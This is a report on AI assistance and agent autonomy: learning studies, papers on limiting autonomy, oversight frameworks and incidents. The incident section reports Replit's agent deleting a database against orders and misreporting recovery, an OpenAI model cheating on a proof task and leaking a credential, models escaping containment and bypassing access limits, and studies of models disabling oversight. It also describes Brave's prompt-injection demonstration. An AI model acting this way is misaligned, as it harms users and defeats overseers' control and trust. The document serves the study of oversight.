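These figures are the average for students with books plus the estimated effects. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, or about five points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but hardly changed exam scores. The good practice scores were a misleading sign of learning, even to the students. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

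GPT Base was often wrong, but its mistakes on a practice problem did little to explain who failed the matching exam problem. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers gave it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. They concluded that students had mainly used it as a crutch. Today's models get far more school mathematics right, so students would get fewer wrong answers but be more tempted to rely on the AI in this way.

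*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults who used a newer model that gave accurate answers. In one experiment, some participants had help from GPT-5 on 12 fraction problems and others did not. Everyone then did three more problems without AI. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57 per cent of the last three, against 74 per cent for the others. They also skipped more problems, 20 per cent against 11.

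That experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment with 585 people, they used a test beforehand instead. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The harm to performance is therefore probably real but smaller than the first experiment suggested, and the loss of persistence is less certain. Participants had little reason to persist, since they earned the same whatever they scored.

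Professionals who use AI to get a job done may learn less from doing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27, and had not completed the tasks significantly faster on average.

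Some of them saved time by handing over the work, while others spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
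| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The experiment assigned access to AI at random, but the programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious or able ones may have chosen the better methods. The groups were also tiny. Liu and colleagues' second experiment showed the same pattern and had the same weakness. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who said they had asked for hints.

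The programmers' largest gap was in debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. A company that expects junior programmers to check AI-written code may therefore be depriving them of the practice they need for that work. Bainbridge predicted this problem for the second generation of plant operators.

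### Better tutors and skills worth giving up

The tutoring experiment in Turkey shows that design matters, because the same underlying model did harm as GPT Base and almost none as GPT Tutor. But GPT Tutor had both correct solutions and a rule against giving answers, which GPT Base lacked, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Students who used GPT Tutor also did no better on the exam than students with books.

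Later designs have had modest success. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes an experiment in which one group of students worked through problems in a fixed order and another got problems that an algorithm chose to suit their progress. The personalized order raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations, but both groups had an AI tutor, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI tutoring is better than ordinary teaching. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found their most encouraging results when AI help was part of a system in which students worked to master each exercise, though the gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant.

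*Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?*, a meta-analysis of 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, reports more favourable results. The average benefit was fairly large (*g* = 0.61), and students who were good at managing their own learning gained much more (0.86) than those who were not (0.28). Not all the studies were randomized, but this difference fits the other evidence. Students who most need a teacher's supervision may be the least able to learn from a chatbot alone.

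Assistance can also be useful when the user learns nothing from it. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, which benefited their patients whether or not the doctors improved. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an observational study of more than 17,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 29.5 per cent of patients examined with AI and 27.3 per cent of those examined without it. However, the extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and detection of advanced adenomas did not improve.

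Some skills are not worth preserving. Accountants no longer add up long columns by hand, and few clients would want them to. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because programmers can easily look up the exact form of a command. They expect remembering such details to matter less than designing a system. If the aim is to produce good work, practising a task that a machine does reliably takes time that could be spent on something else.

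This argument is sound for skills that people don't need to catch the machine's mistakes. An accountant who cannot add a long column quickly can still see that a company with ten employees did not spend a billion pounds on salaries. A programmer who has forgotten a command gets an error message. But a programmer who cannot follow what the code does may not recognize a security flaw, because the program runs normally. People also need to keep the skills they would use if the machine may suddenly be unavailable. Bastani and colleagues give the example of American aviation regulators, who advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly without it.

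People may also need one skill to learn another. An experienced mathematician can let software do the fractions, but a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra. Handing over a routine task is therefore safer for an expert than for a beginner, even if they use the same software and get the same result that day.

### What is the user's oversight worth?

A company may overestimate how many mistakes human review will catch if it assumes that its AI and its staff make mistakes independently. If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and staff are wrong in 10 per cent, both will be wrong together in only 0.5 per cent of cases if their mistakes are independent. But if staff accept half of the AI's wrong answers, mistakes will get through in 2.5 per cent of cases, five times as many, even though a person approves every decision.

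The value of that approval depends on the share of mistakes the person would catch, which can change even if the product doesn't. A lawyer who checked everything in January may check very little by June, and a new employee may never learn to check. A trial with careful experts is therefore poor evidence of how safe the software will be in ordinary use. Users may not be able to correct the estimate either. The students in Turkey, for example, did not notice that they had learned less.

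User oversight is most useful when people can do the task themselves and reach their own view before they see the AI's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends deciding in advance when people and AI should judge a research question independently. Oversight is also useful when mistakes are obvious or easy to find, even if the user has limited skill. It is least useful when a beginner relies on fluent advice about something hard to verify, which is when many people most want an adviser.

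Low autonomy limits some dangers. A chatbot that can only talk cannot delete a database, and a user who doubts its advice has time to ask someone else. But a seller who relies on users to catch mistakes is relying on people whose judgment the product may already have weakened. If so, their approval is not an independent safeguard, and a low autonomy grade does not show how much protection is left.

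## Do risks grow as a system acts more on its own?

A low autonomy grade is weak evidence that a product is safe, but a high grade could still be a warning. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control to an agent. They think developers should stop short of full autonomy, where people have no control left.

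### The argument for stopping short

Mitchell and colleagues sort agents into five levels by how much of a program the AI model controls. The last column gives examples from a hypothetical hotel that uses a model to handle email from guests.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | Summarizes an email |
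| Router | When the program takes one path or another | How each path works | Sends the email to billing or to bookings |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | What the program does | Chooses a search tool and looks up the guest's booking |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Looks up the booking, changes it, refunds the difference and writes to the guest |
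| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing | Writes a program to reach a booking system that nobody had connected |

To work out what changes between levels, they collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and identified 14 values that agents might serve or harm. They judged that more autonomy mainly adds risk for nine of these: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. They judged that it could add both risks and benefits for the other five: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. For example, an agent that organizes someone's documents may save that person hours, but they could lose those hours fixing a chain of mistakes.

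Autonomy also brings benefits, so this tally alone would not justify avoiding the top level. The case for avoiding it depends on the top level being different in kind. At the first four levels, developers choose what code the agent can run, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, the agent writes its own code and could create a security breach that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit from full autonomy that would outweigh this risk.

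They also give a Cold War example. In 1980, American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and it took people comparing different warning systems to discover that the alarm was false.

Mitchell and colleagues predict that risk rises with autonomy, but they did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. The missile alarm is good evidence for keeping people in control of irreversible decisions. The officers could check one system against another, though, while someone approving an agent's work often has only the agent's own account of it.

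The definition of the top level is also awkward. According to the table, a coding agent reaches it by writing and running a program, even if a programmer approves every command. An agent that pays bills all night with a fixed set of banking tools is one level lower. Writing code increases an agent's agency, or what it can do, but has little bearing on how much a person has to be involved. Elsewhere, the paper narrows its target to agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". That would exclude the supervised coding agent, but to apply this definition, a developer would have to know in advance whether an agent could get past its constraints.

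The risks of humanlikeness depend even less on autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues say that autonomy increases these risks, which include addiction, dependence and emotional entanglement. But they also say that every level carries them, and that even a simple processor, the lowest level on their scale, can be uncannily humanlike. A companion app that only sends messages could therefore be at the lowest level and still cause these harms.

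### A second argument and its critics

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion from a different definition. They use a scale from 1990 with three levels: a system achieves objectives that people set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. A coding agent that fixes bugs overnight might be fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition but not by this one, because a programmer chose the goal.

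Adewumi and colleagues give 12 arguments, covering risks from job losses to human extinction. The most serious is that an AI able to change its goals might adopt one that is disastrous for people. They cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models tried to disable oversight when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The study shows that models can behave this way, but not how often they would without the nudge.

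The OECD's count of AI incidents in the news is weak evidence that risks grow with autonomy. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose sharply from February 2023 to more than 600. Adewumi and colleagues expect full autonomy to push it higher. But the rise began a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, which at the time could only converse. More people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it, which could explain the increase.

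The paper also answers six objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| People are a bottleneck, so society would advance faster without them in the loop | People would become redundant and lose their sense of value |
| Developers can make AI friendly to humanity | They already try, and training a model to be helpful can conflict with training it to be harmless |
| Laws and company safety programmes manage the risk | They are worthwhile but do not guarantee safety |
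| Agents can adapt their behaviour to help people reach their goals | An agent that can change its own goal might stop doing so |
| A truly autonomous agent must be ethical, on Kant's view of autonomy | People are autonomous and often act unethically |
| Full autonomy is impossible because a rational AI would never change its final goal | Reconsidering goals is a hallmark of intelligence, and recent models show signs of it |

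The replies about friendly AI and safety programmes are convincing, because methods that reduce a risk may still leave too much of it. The first reply is unconvincing, because a patient waiting for a new drug could reasonably care more about getting it a year sooner than about the researchers' sense of value.

The paper's conclusion is also hard to deny because its definition of full autonomy includes the absence of responsible oversight, which few people would defend. Most of the disagreement is about what responsible oversight means for each use, which Adewumi and colleagues leave to developers to decide.

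### Three replies to both papers

People make mistakes too, so the risk from an agent has to be compared with that from whoever would otherwise do the work. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents do not become inconsistent because they are hungry, tired or in a bad mood. Some writers apply this argument to weapons. Adewumi and colleagues cite Riesen's (2022) moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, but object that nobody has explained how to validate that reliability. The objection is strong for weapons, because the only realistic test is a war, but much weaker for a driverless taxi, whose owner can compare its crashes with those of human drivers over millions of miles.

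Requiring a person to approve or supervise a system's actions can also remove its benefit. Automatic emergency braking would be useless if the car had to ask for permission first, and a small charity may have nobody to supervise an agent that answers enquiries at night. But some benefits of robots don't require autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues mention robots that defuse bombs, which keep people out of danger, but an operator could steer such a robot from a distance.

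The strongest objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that the semi-autonomous systems they recommend, in which people keep some control, can be worse than either full autonomy or full human control if people supervise badly. Studies of partly automated cars suggest that drivers may stop watching the road and then take over late. A company may also leave out automatic checks because it assumes that the supervisor will catch any mistakes, and end up with neither automatic checks nor effective supervision. But this is a reason to remove the supervisor only if the system is good enough to do without one or has other safeguards that are better. Taking the driver out of a car that cannot handle a stopped lorry, for example, would make it more dangerous.

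### How autonomous action causes harm

Incidents from 2025 and 2026 show several ways in which acting alone can turn an ordinary mistake into a serious one.

**Errors compound.** In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. By Gupta's account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Each move then gave a file the same name and overwrote the previous one, so only the last file survived. The usual formula for long tasks assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. Here, one failure turned every later step into a deletion, although each would have been correct if the folder had existed. Someone asked to approve each move might have approved them all, but someone moving the files by hand would probably have noticed that the folder was missing.

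**Some actions are hard to undo.** The same month, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change anything, then told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and got it back, which was possible only because Replit had kept a copy. A user who believed the agent could have lost the data.

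**Outsiders can hijack an agent through what it reads.** A language model takes in its user's instructions and the text of a web page in the same form, so it may treat text on the page as an instruction. In August 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave demonstrated this with Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent. They hid instructions in a comment on a Reddit page and asked the agent to summarize the page. The agent followed the hidden instructions and gave away information that would have let an attacker take over the user's account.

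This was a demonstration by a competitor, not a real theft, but anyone could have posted such a comment. A chatbot with no access to the user's accounts could at worst have produced a bad summary. The agent's access made the leak possible, and because it acted autonomously, the user had no chance to object after making the request.

**Responsibility becomes unclear.** When an agent acts on the internet, investigators may not know whose it is. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a report by Transluce, an AI research organization, that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into the US Education Department's civil rights website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no evidence that the attempt had affected its website or databases.

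In another case, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The authorities did not learn of it until September, so for about three months the people responsible for patients' records had no reason to check them. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

**An agent working unattended can pursue a mistaken goal.** TechSpot reports that an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access credential in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. The task was harmless. The researcher presumably wanted a proof, but the model was pursuing a passing result, and nobody was there to point out the mistake.

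### A shutdown that failed

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), a new rule required staff to pause the run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

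On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access while trying to answer a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, according to TechSpot, and two and a half hours passed before anyone halted the run by hand. That is about five times as long as the August rule seems to allow. The run continued for that long even though a person was on the loop throughout and the warning arrived in time.

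OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let these models use the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This system would have helped in September, provided someone gave the order.

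Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing. Axios reports that someone had accidentally given them internet access, though TechSpot writes that they "escaped". If Axios is right, the mistake made the same instructions more dangerous by extending the models' reach, without changing their autonomy.

### How far autonomy has gone

In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. By September 2026, according to TechSpot, Amazon was blocking Meta's shopping agent and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's.

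METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do by themselves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. The length is the time that a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to do many of the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the time for others. It then has each agent attempt every task six times, and fits a curve that has roughly this form:

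chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR's latest results, reported on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show the time horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

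The 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, which reflects an agent's capability rather than its autonomy. METR warns against reading it as the time agents work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a supervisor may have only a few hours to notice a problem in work that would take a person several days.

A 50 per cent chance of success is also too low for most unattended work. If *b* is 1, which we assume here for simplicity, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, which would require many more tasks, so the 16-minute figure only illustrates how much the length of task an agent can handle depends on the reliability required.

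An agent that fails half the time won't necessarily succeed on half of its retries. METR examined GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks were in the first third could let the agent do those unsupervised.

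The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

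Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives those companies' figures as about 16 minutes and nine minutes. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of capability instead of testing the same models on METR's tasks, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by the method alone.

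Agents do worst where success is a matter of judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and staff judged none of them good enough. The best model was borderline, while a year earlier all had been clearly below the standard. Hong (2026) similarly found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. Software can often check a program or a calculation without a person's help, but an agent working alone on a research plan is more likely to make mistakes, and they are harder to catch.

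Unlike METR's figures, which describe what agents could do, the 2025 AI Agent Index describes the agents that companies sell. Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng and colleagues published it in February 2026, after examining public documents on 30 prominent agents and writing to the developers. They graded autonomy by the user's role, on the five-level scale that runs from operator to observer. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, while browser agents were at levels 4 and 5, where the user has little chance to intervene during a task.

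Developers disclosed much less about safety than about what their products could do. For 25 of the 30 agents, the Index found no published results from internal safety tests, and for 23 it found no information about testing by outsiders. Thirteen agents had especially high autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. The other agents are not necessarily unsafe, since companies may run tests that they do not publish. But a customer choosing between two highly autonomous agents usually has no evidence for comparing their risks. The Index predates the current models, and some developers may have published more since.

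### Likelihood, severity and correction

Autonomy can affect the risk of a task through three quantities:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that nobody corrects it in time × severity of an uncorrected error.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 10,000 invoices, each for less than £500. The agent makes 100 errors, such as paying the wrong supplier or misplacing a decimal point. The invented figures below compare three ways of running the agent.

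| Arrangement | Errors | Share corrected in time | Average cost if uncorrected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves each payment | 100 | 20% | £400 | £32,000 |
| The agent pays alone, but the bank refuses payments over £500 and holds the rest for a day while software compares them with orders | 100 | 70% | £100 | £3,000 |
| The agent pays alone, with no limit, delay or check | 100 | 0% | £2,000 | £200,000 |

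The number of errors is the same in each row because the agent is the same. Moving from the first arrangement to the second increases autonomy but reduces the total cost, because the clerk, unlike the software, has got used to clicking "approve". The second and third arrangements are equally autonomous, yet one costs more than 60 times as much as the other. A clerk who caught 95 per cent of the errors would reduce the cost in the first row to £2,000 and would be the best safeguard of the three.

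Mitchell and colleagues are therefore right that risk grows with autonomy when a company removes a competent supervisor and changes nothing else. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, and there is one fewer chance to correct them. The claim does not hold as a rule for comparing products, because a more autonomous product may also be more accurate, have less access or include better automatic checks, none of which an autonomy grade measures.

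Expected cost is a reasonable guide for invoices, because the company can absorb a bad payment and learn from it. It works poorly for decisions like the one in 1980, when a single uncorrected error could have started a nuclear war. A record of ordinary performance could not show that such an error was rare enough to accept. The case for requiring a person's approval is strongest for such decisions, provided that the person has time to decide and a separate source of evidence to check.

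## What oversight does each class need?

Someone who oversees an agent needs time, knowledge, attention and the power to intervene. How much of each they need depends on when they get involved. They can do the work themselves with the agent's help, approve each action, stop an action under way, or review the results afterwards. A clerk could use any of these methods to oversee an agent that pays a company's invoices.

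If the clerk makes the payments and the agent only fills in forms, the clerk needs as much knowledge as before and nearly as much time. Making the payments keeps the clerk attentive, because it is hard to pay a supplier without looking at who it is. The clerk has full control over each payment and stays in practice.

Approving a payment that the agent has prepared takes perhaps ten seconds instead of three minutes. That is enough time to see that the amount looks plausible but not to compare it with the order. The clerk can still refuse any payment, but it is hard to stay attentive when almost every request is fine.

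A clerk who can only stop an AI agent's payments has to be available whenever the agent is running, and has to recognize a mistake before the money leaves, without being prompted to look at any particular payment. If a payment clears in a second, the clerk can't stop it in time.

A clerk who reviews payments the next morning can choose a quiet hour and spend most of it on the unusual ones. But a later review can't prevent mistakes, so it works only for those the company can reverse or afford. The clerk also needs records from a source other than the agent, such as bank statements, because an agent can misreport what it did, as Replit's did.

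### Controls and certificates

Feng and colleagues set out the controls that a user should have at each of their five levels, and the design problems that remain:

| User's role | Main controls | Unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1: operator | Starts every action and accepts or rejects every suggestion | Recognizing which choices depend on the user's preferences |
| 2: collaborator | Edits the plan and the agent's work, and can take over at any time | Handing over a half-finished task |
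| 3: consultant | Pauses the agent, comments and asks for changes | Consulting the user at the right time |
| 4: approver | Chooses in advance which actions need approval, then approves or refuses them | Keeping approval from becoming automatic |
| 5: observer | Reads the activity log and can switch everything off | Knowing when to use the off-switch |

At level 4, an agent with aims of its own could also gradually persuade a user who has stopped reading its requests to approve riskier actions. At level 5, Feng and colleagues think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for work so complex that the user's involvement would add errors, and for agents in a closed environment where mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

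Under one proposal, an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would cover only a particular combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer who gave the agent access to a database would have to renew it.

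A certificate would help testers decide what to examine. At levels 2 and 3, they could focus on whether the agent asks for feedback at the right moments, and at levels 4 and 5, on its long-term planning. It would also help developers combine agents. A group of level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so rarely that people would struggle to steer them.

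However, certifying an agent does not guarantee that its user will review its requests. If the user of a level 4 agent approves every request without reading it, the agent behaves much like a level 5 agent.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code originally asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

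Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the agent presumably gave up long before 750 sessions, so experienced users may have differed from newer ones from the start.

Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study therefore does not show how many harmful actions users would have caught.

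The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have asked at the right moments.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. These estimates come from Claude, which sometimes classified actions as involving people when they did not, so the true shares are probably lower. Only 0.8 per cent of all the actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones.

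Newer evidence casts doubt on approval as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But in a controlled experiment, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

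An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have caught 943 commands instead of 937.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a live database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was explaining why it had made the automated check the default. But real users would match the check only if they refused dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

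People may supervise plans better than individual actions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, but only 3 per cent of individual actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. However, users may reject a plan simply because they want something different, and a sensible plan can still include a dangerous command. Experts also have more to watch, because each of their instructions set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's.

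In its February study, Anthropic advised governments not to require approval of every action and to focus instead on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The later experiment supports the advice against requiring approval of every action. The advice to focus on monitoring and intervention has less support, because the experiment did not test how many dangerous actions people catch when they monitor an agent without approving each step.

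### Reviewing everything or only some actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action and catches half the harmful ones, they need just over eight hours a day and miss five harmful actions.

Alternatively, software could flag 100 actions, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. In the same eight hours, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each flagged action and catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones. On average, 0.8 of the flagged harmful actions would get through, plus the two that the software missed, for a total of 2.8. In general,

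harmful actions that get through = *H* × (1 − *f* × *c*),

where *H* is the number of harmful actions, *f* is the share of them that the software flags, and *c* is the share of those that the reviewer catches. Selective review lets fewer through if *f* × *c* is greater than the share the reviewer would catch by checking everything. Here, 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72, which is greater than 0.5.

A full review does slightly better if the software flags only five of the harmful actions, because the reviewer would then catch 4.5 of them on average and 5.5 would get through. It also does better if the reviewer would catch more than 72 per cent of the harmful actions by checking everything, which might be realistic for a short list of simple actions.

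Severity can also reverse the result. If the eight flagged actions would each cost £100 and the two unflagged ones £10,000, a full review that catches half of each kind leaves an expected loss of £10,400, while selective review leaves £20,080, even though it lets fewer harmful actions through. This could happen in practice because software that looks for familiar mistakes may miss an unusual and expensive one. A company could reduce this risk by requiring approval for every very costly or irreversible action, whether or not the software flags it.

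The company also has to check a random sample of unflagged actions to find out what the software misses. With two harmful actions among 900, checking 50 actions a day without error would find one about every nine days. It could therefore take months to learn whether the software flags 80 per cent of harmful actions or only 50 per cent.

### Capability and permission

Reviewers need a way to decide which agents may act without approval. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by staff at ExxonMobil, describes a procedure for grading what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do.

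| Level | Capability | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a result when called | Does one limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Recommends actions, which people carry out |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person defines | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or another safeguard |
| 4 | Works out and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving the steps |
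| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts to changes | Makes decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first grade the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level they can consider. They then judge whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible damage, whether people could reverse it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. If it is too high even at level 1, the agent needs a redesign.

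The paper applies this to two of the company's systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has capability 4 but is limited to permission 3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Its components each have only capability 3, but together they can diagnose a gap and fix it, so reviewers have to grade the whole system.

The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has capability 3 but may only advise, because a company cannot easily undo installing the wrong equipment in a well. According to the paper, engineers are expected to catch bad recommendations, but there is no independent record to check the system's output against. An engineer may therefore struggle to tell when it is wrong.

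### The TrustX risk tiers

Liu and colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute classify agents by risk in the TrustX framework, which scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The last column below shows one possible scoring of the invoice agent, assuming it makes payments on its own with the £500 limit, one-day hold and software check in place.

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Invoice agent |
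|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is in the loop for every action | No live oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | Whole organization | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Carries out transactions | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Outside systems | 3 |
| Blast radius | One user | Whole organization or the public | 2 |
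| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs many agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or highly valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Does not combine data | Draws inferences across sessions | 1 |
| Data egress | Restricted outputs | Many tools or external routes | 2 |

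An agent is in Tier 3, the highest, if any of its scores is 3 or if it is fully autonomous on Feng and colleagues' scale. Otherwise, any score of 2 puts it in Tier 2. Tier 1 calls for controls such as documentation and activity logs. Tier 2 adds limits on behaviour, an off-switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may require the board's approval.

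Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score, with 1.5 as the boundary between low and medium risk. The average cannot change the tier, because reaching 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out Tier 1. Apart from the adjustment for autonomy level, the tier is the highest score. Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that low scores should not hide one serious risk.

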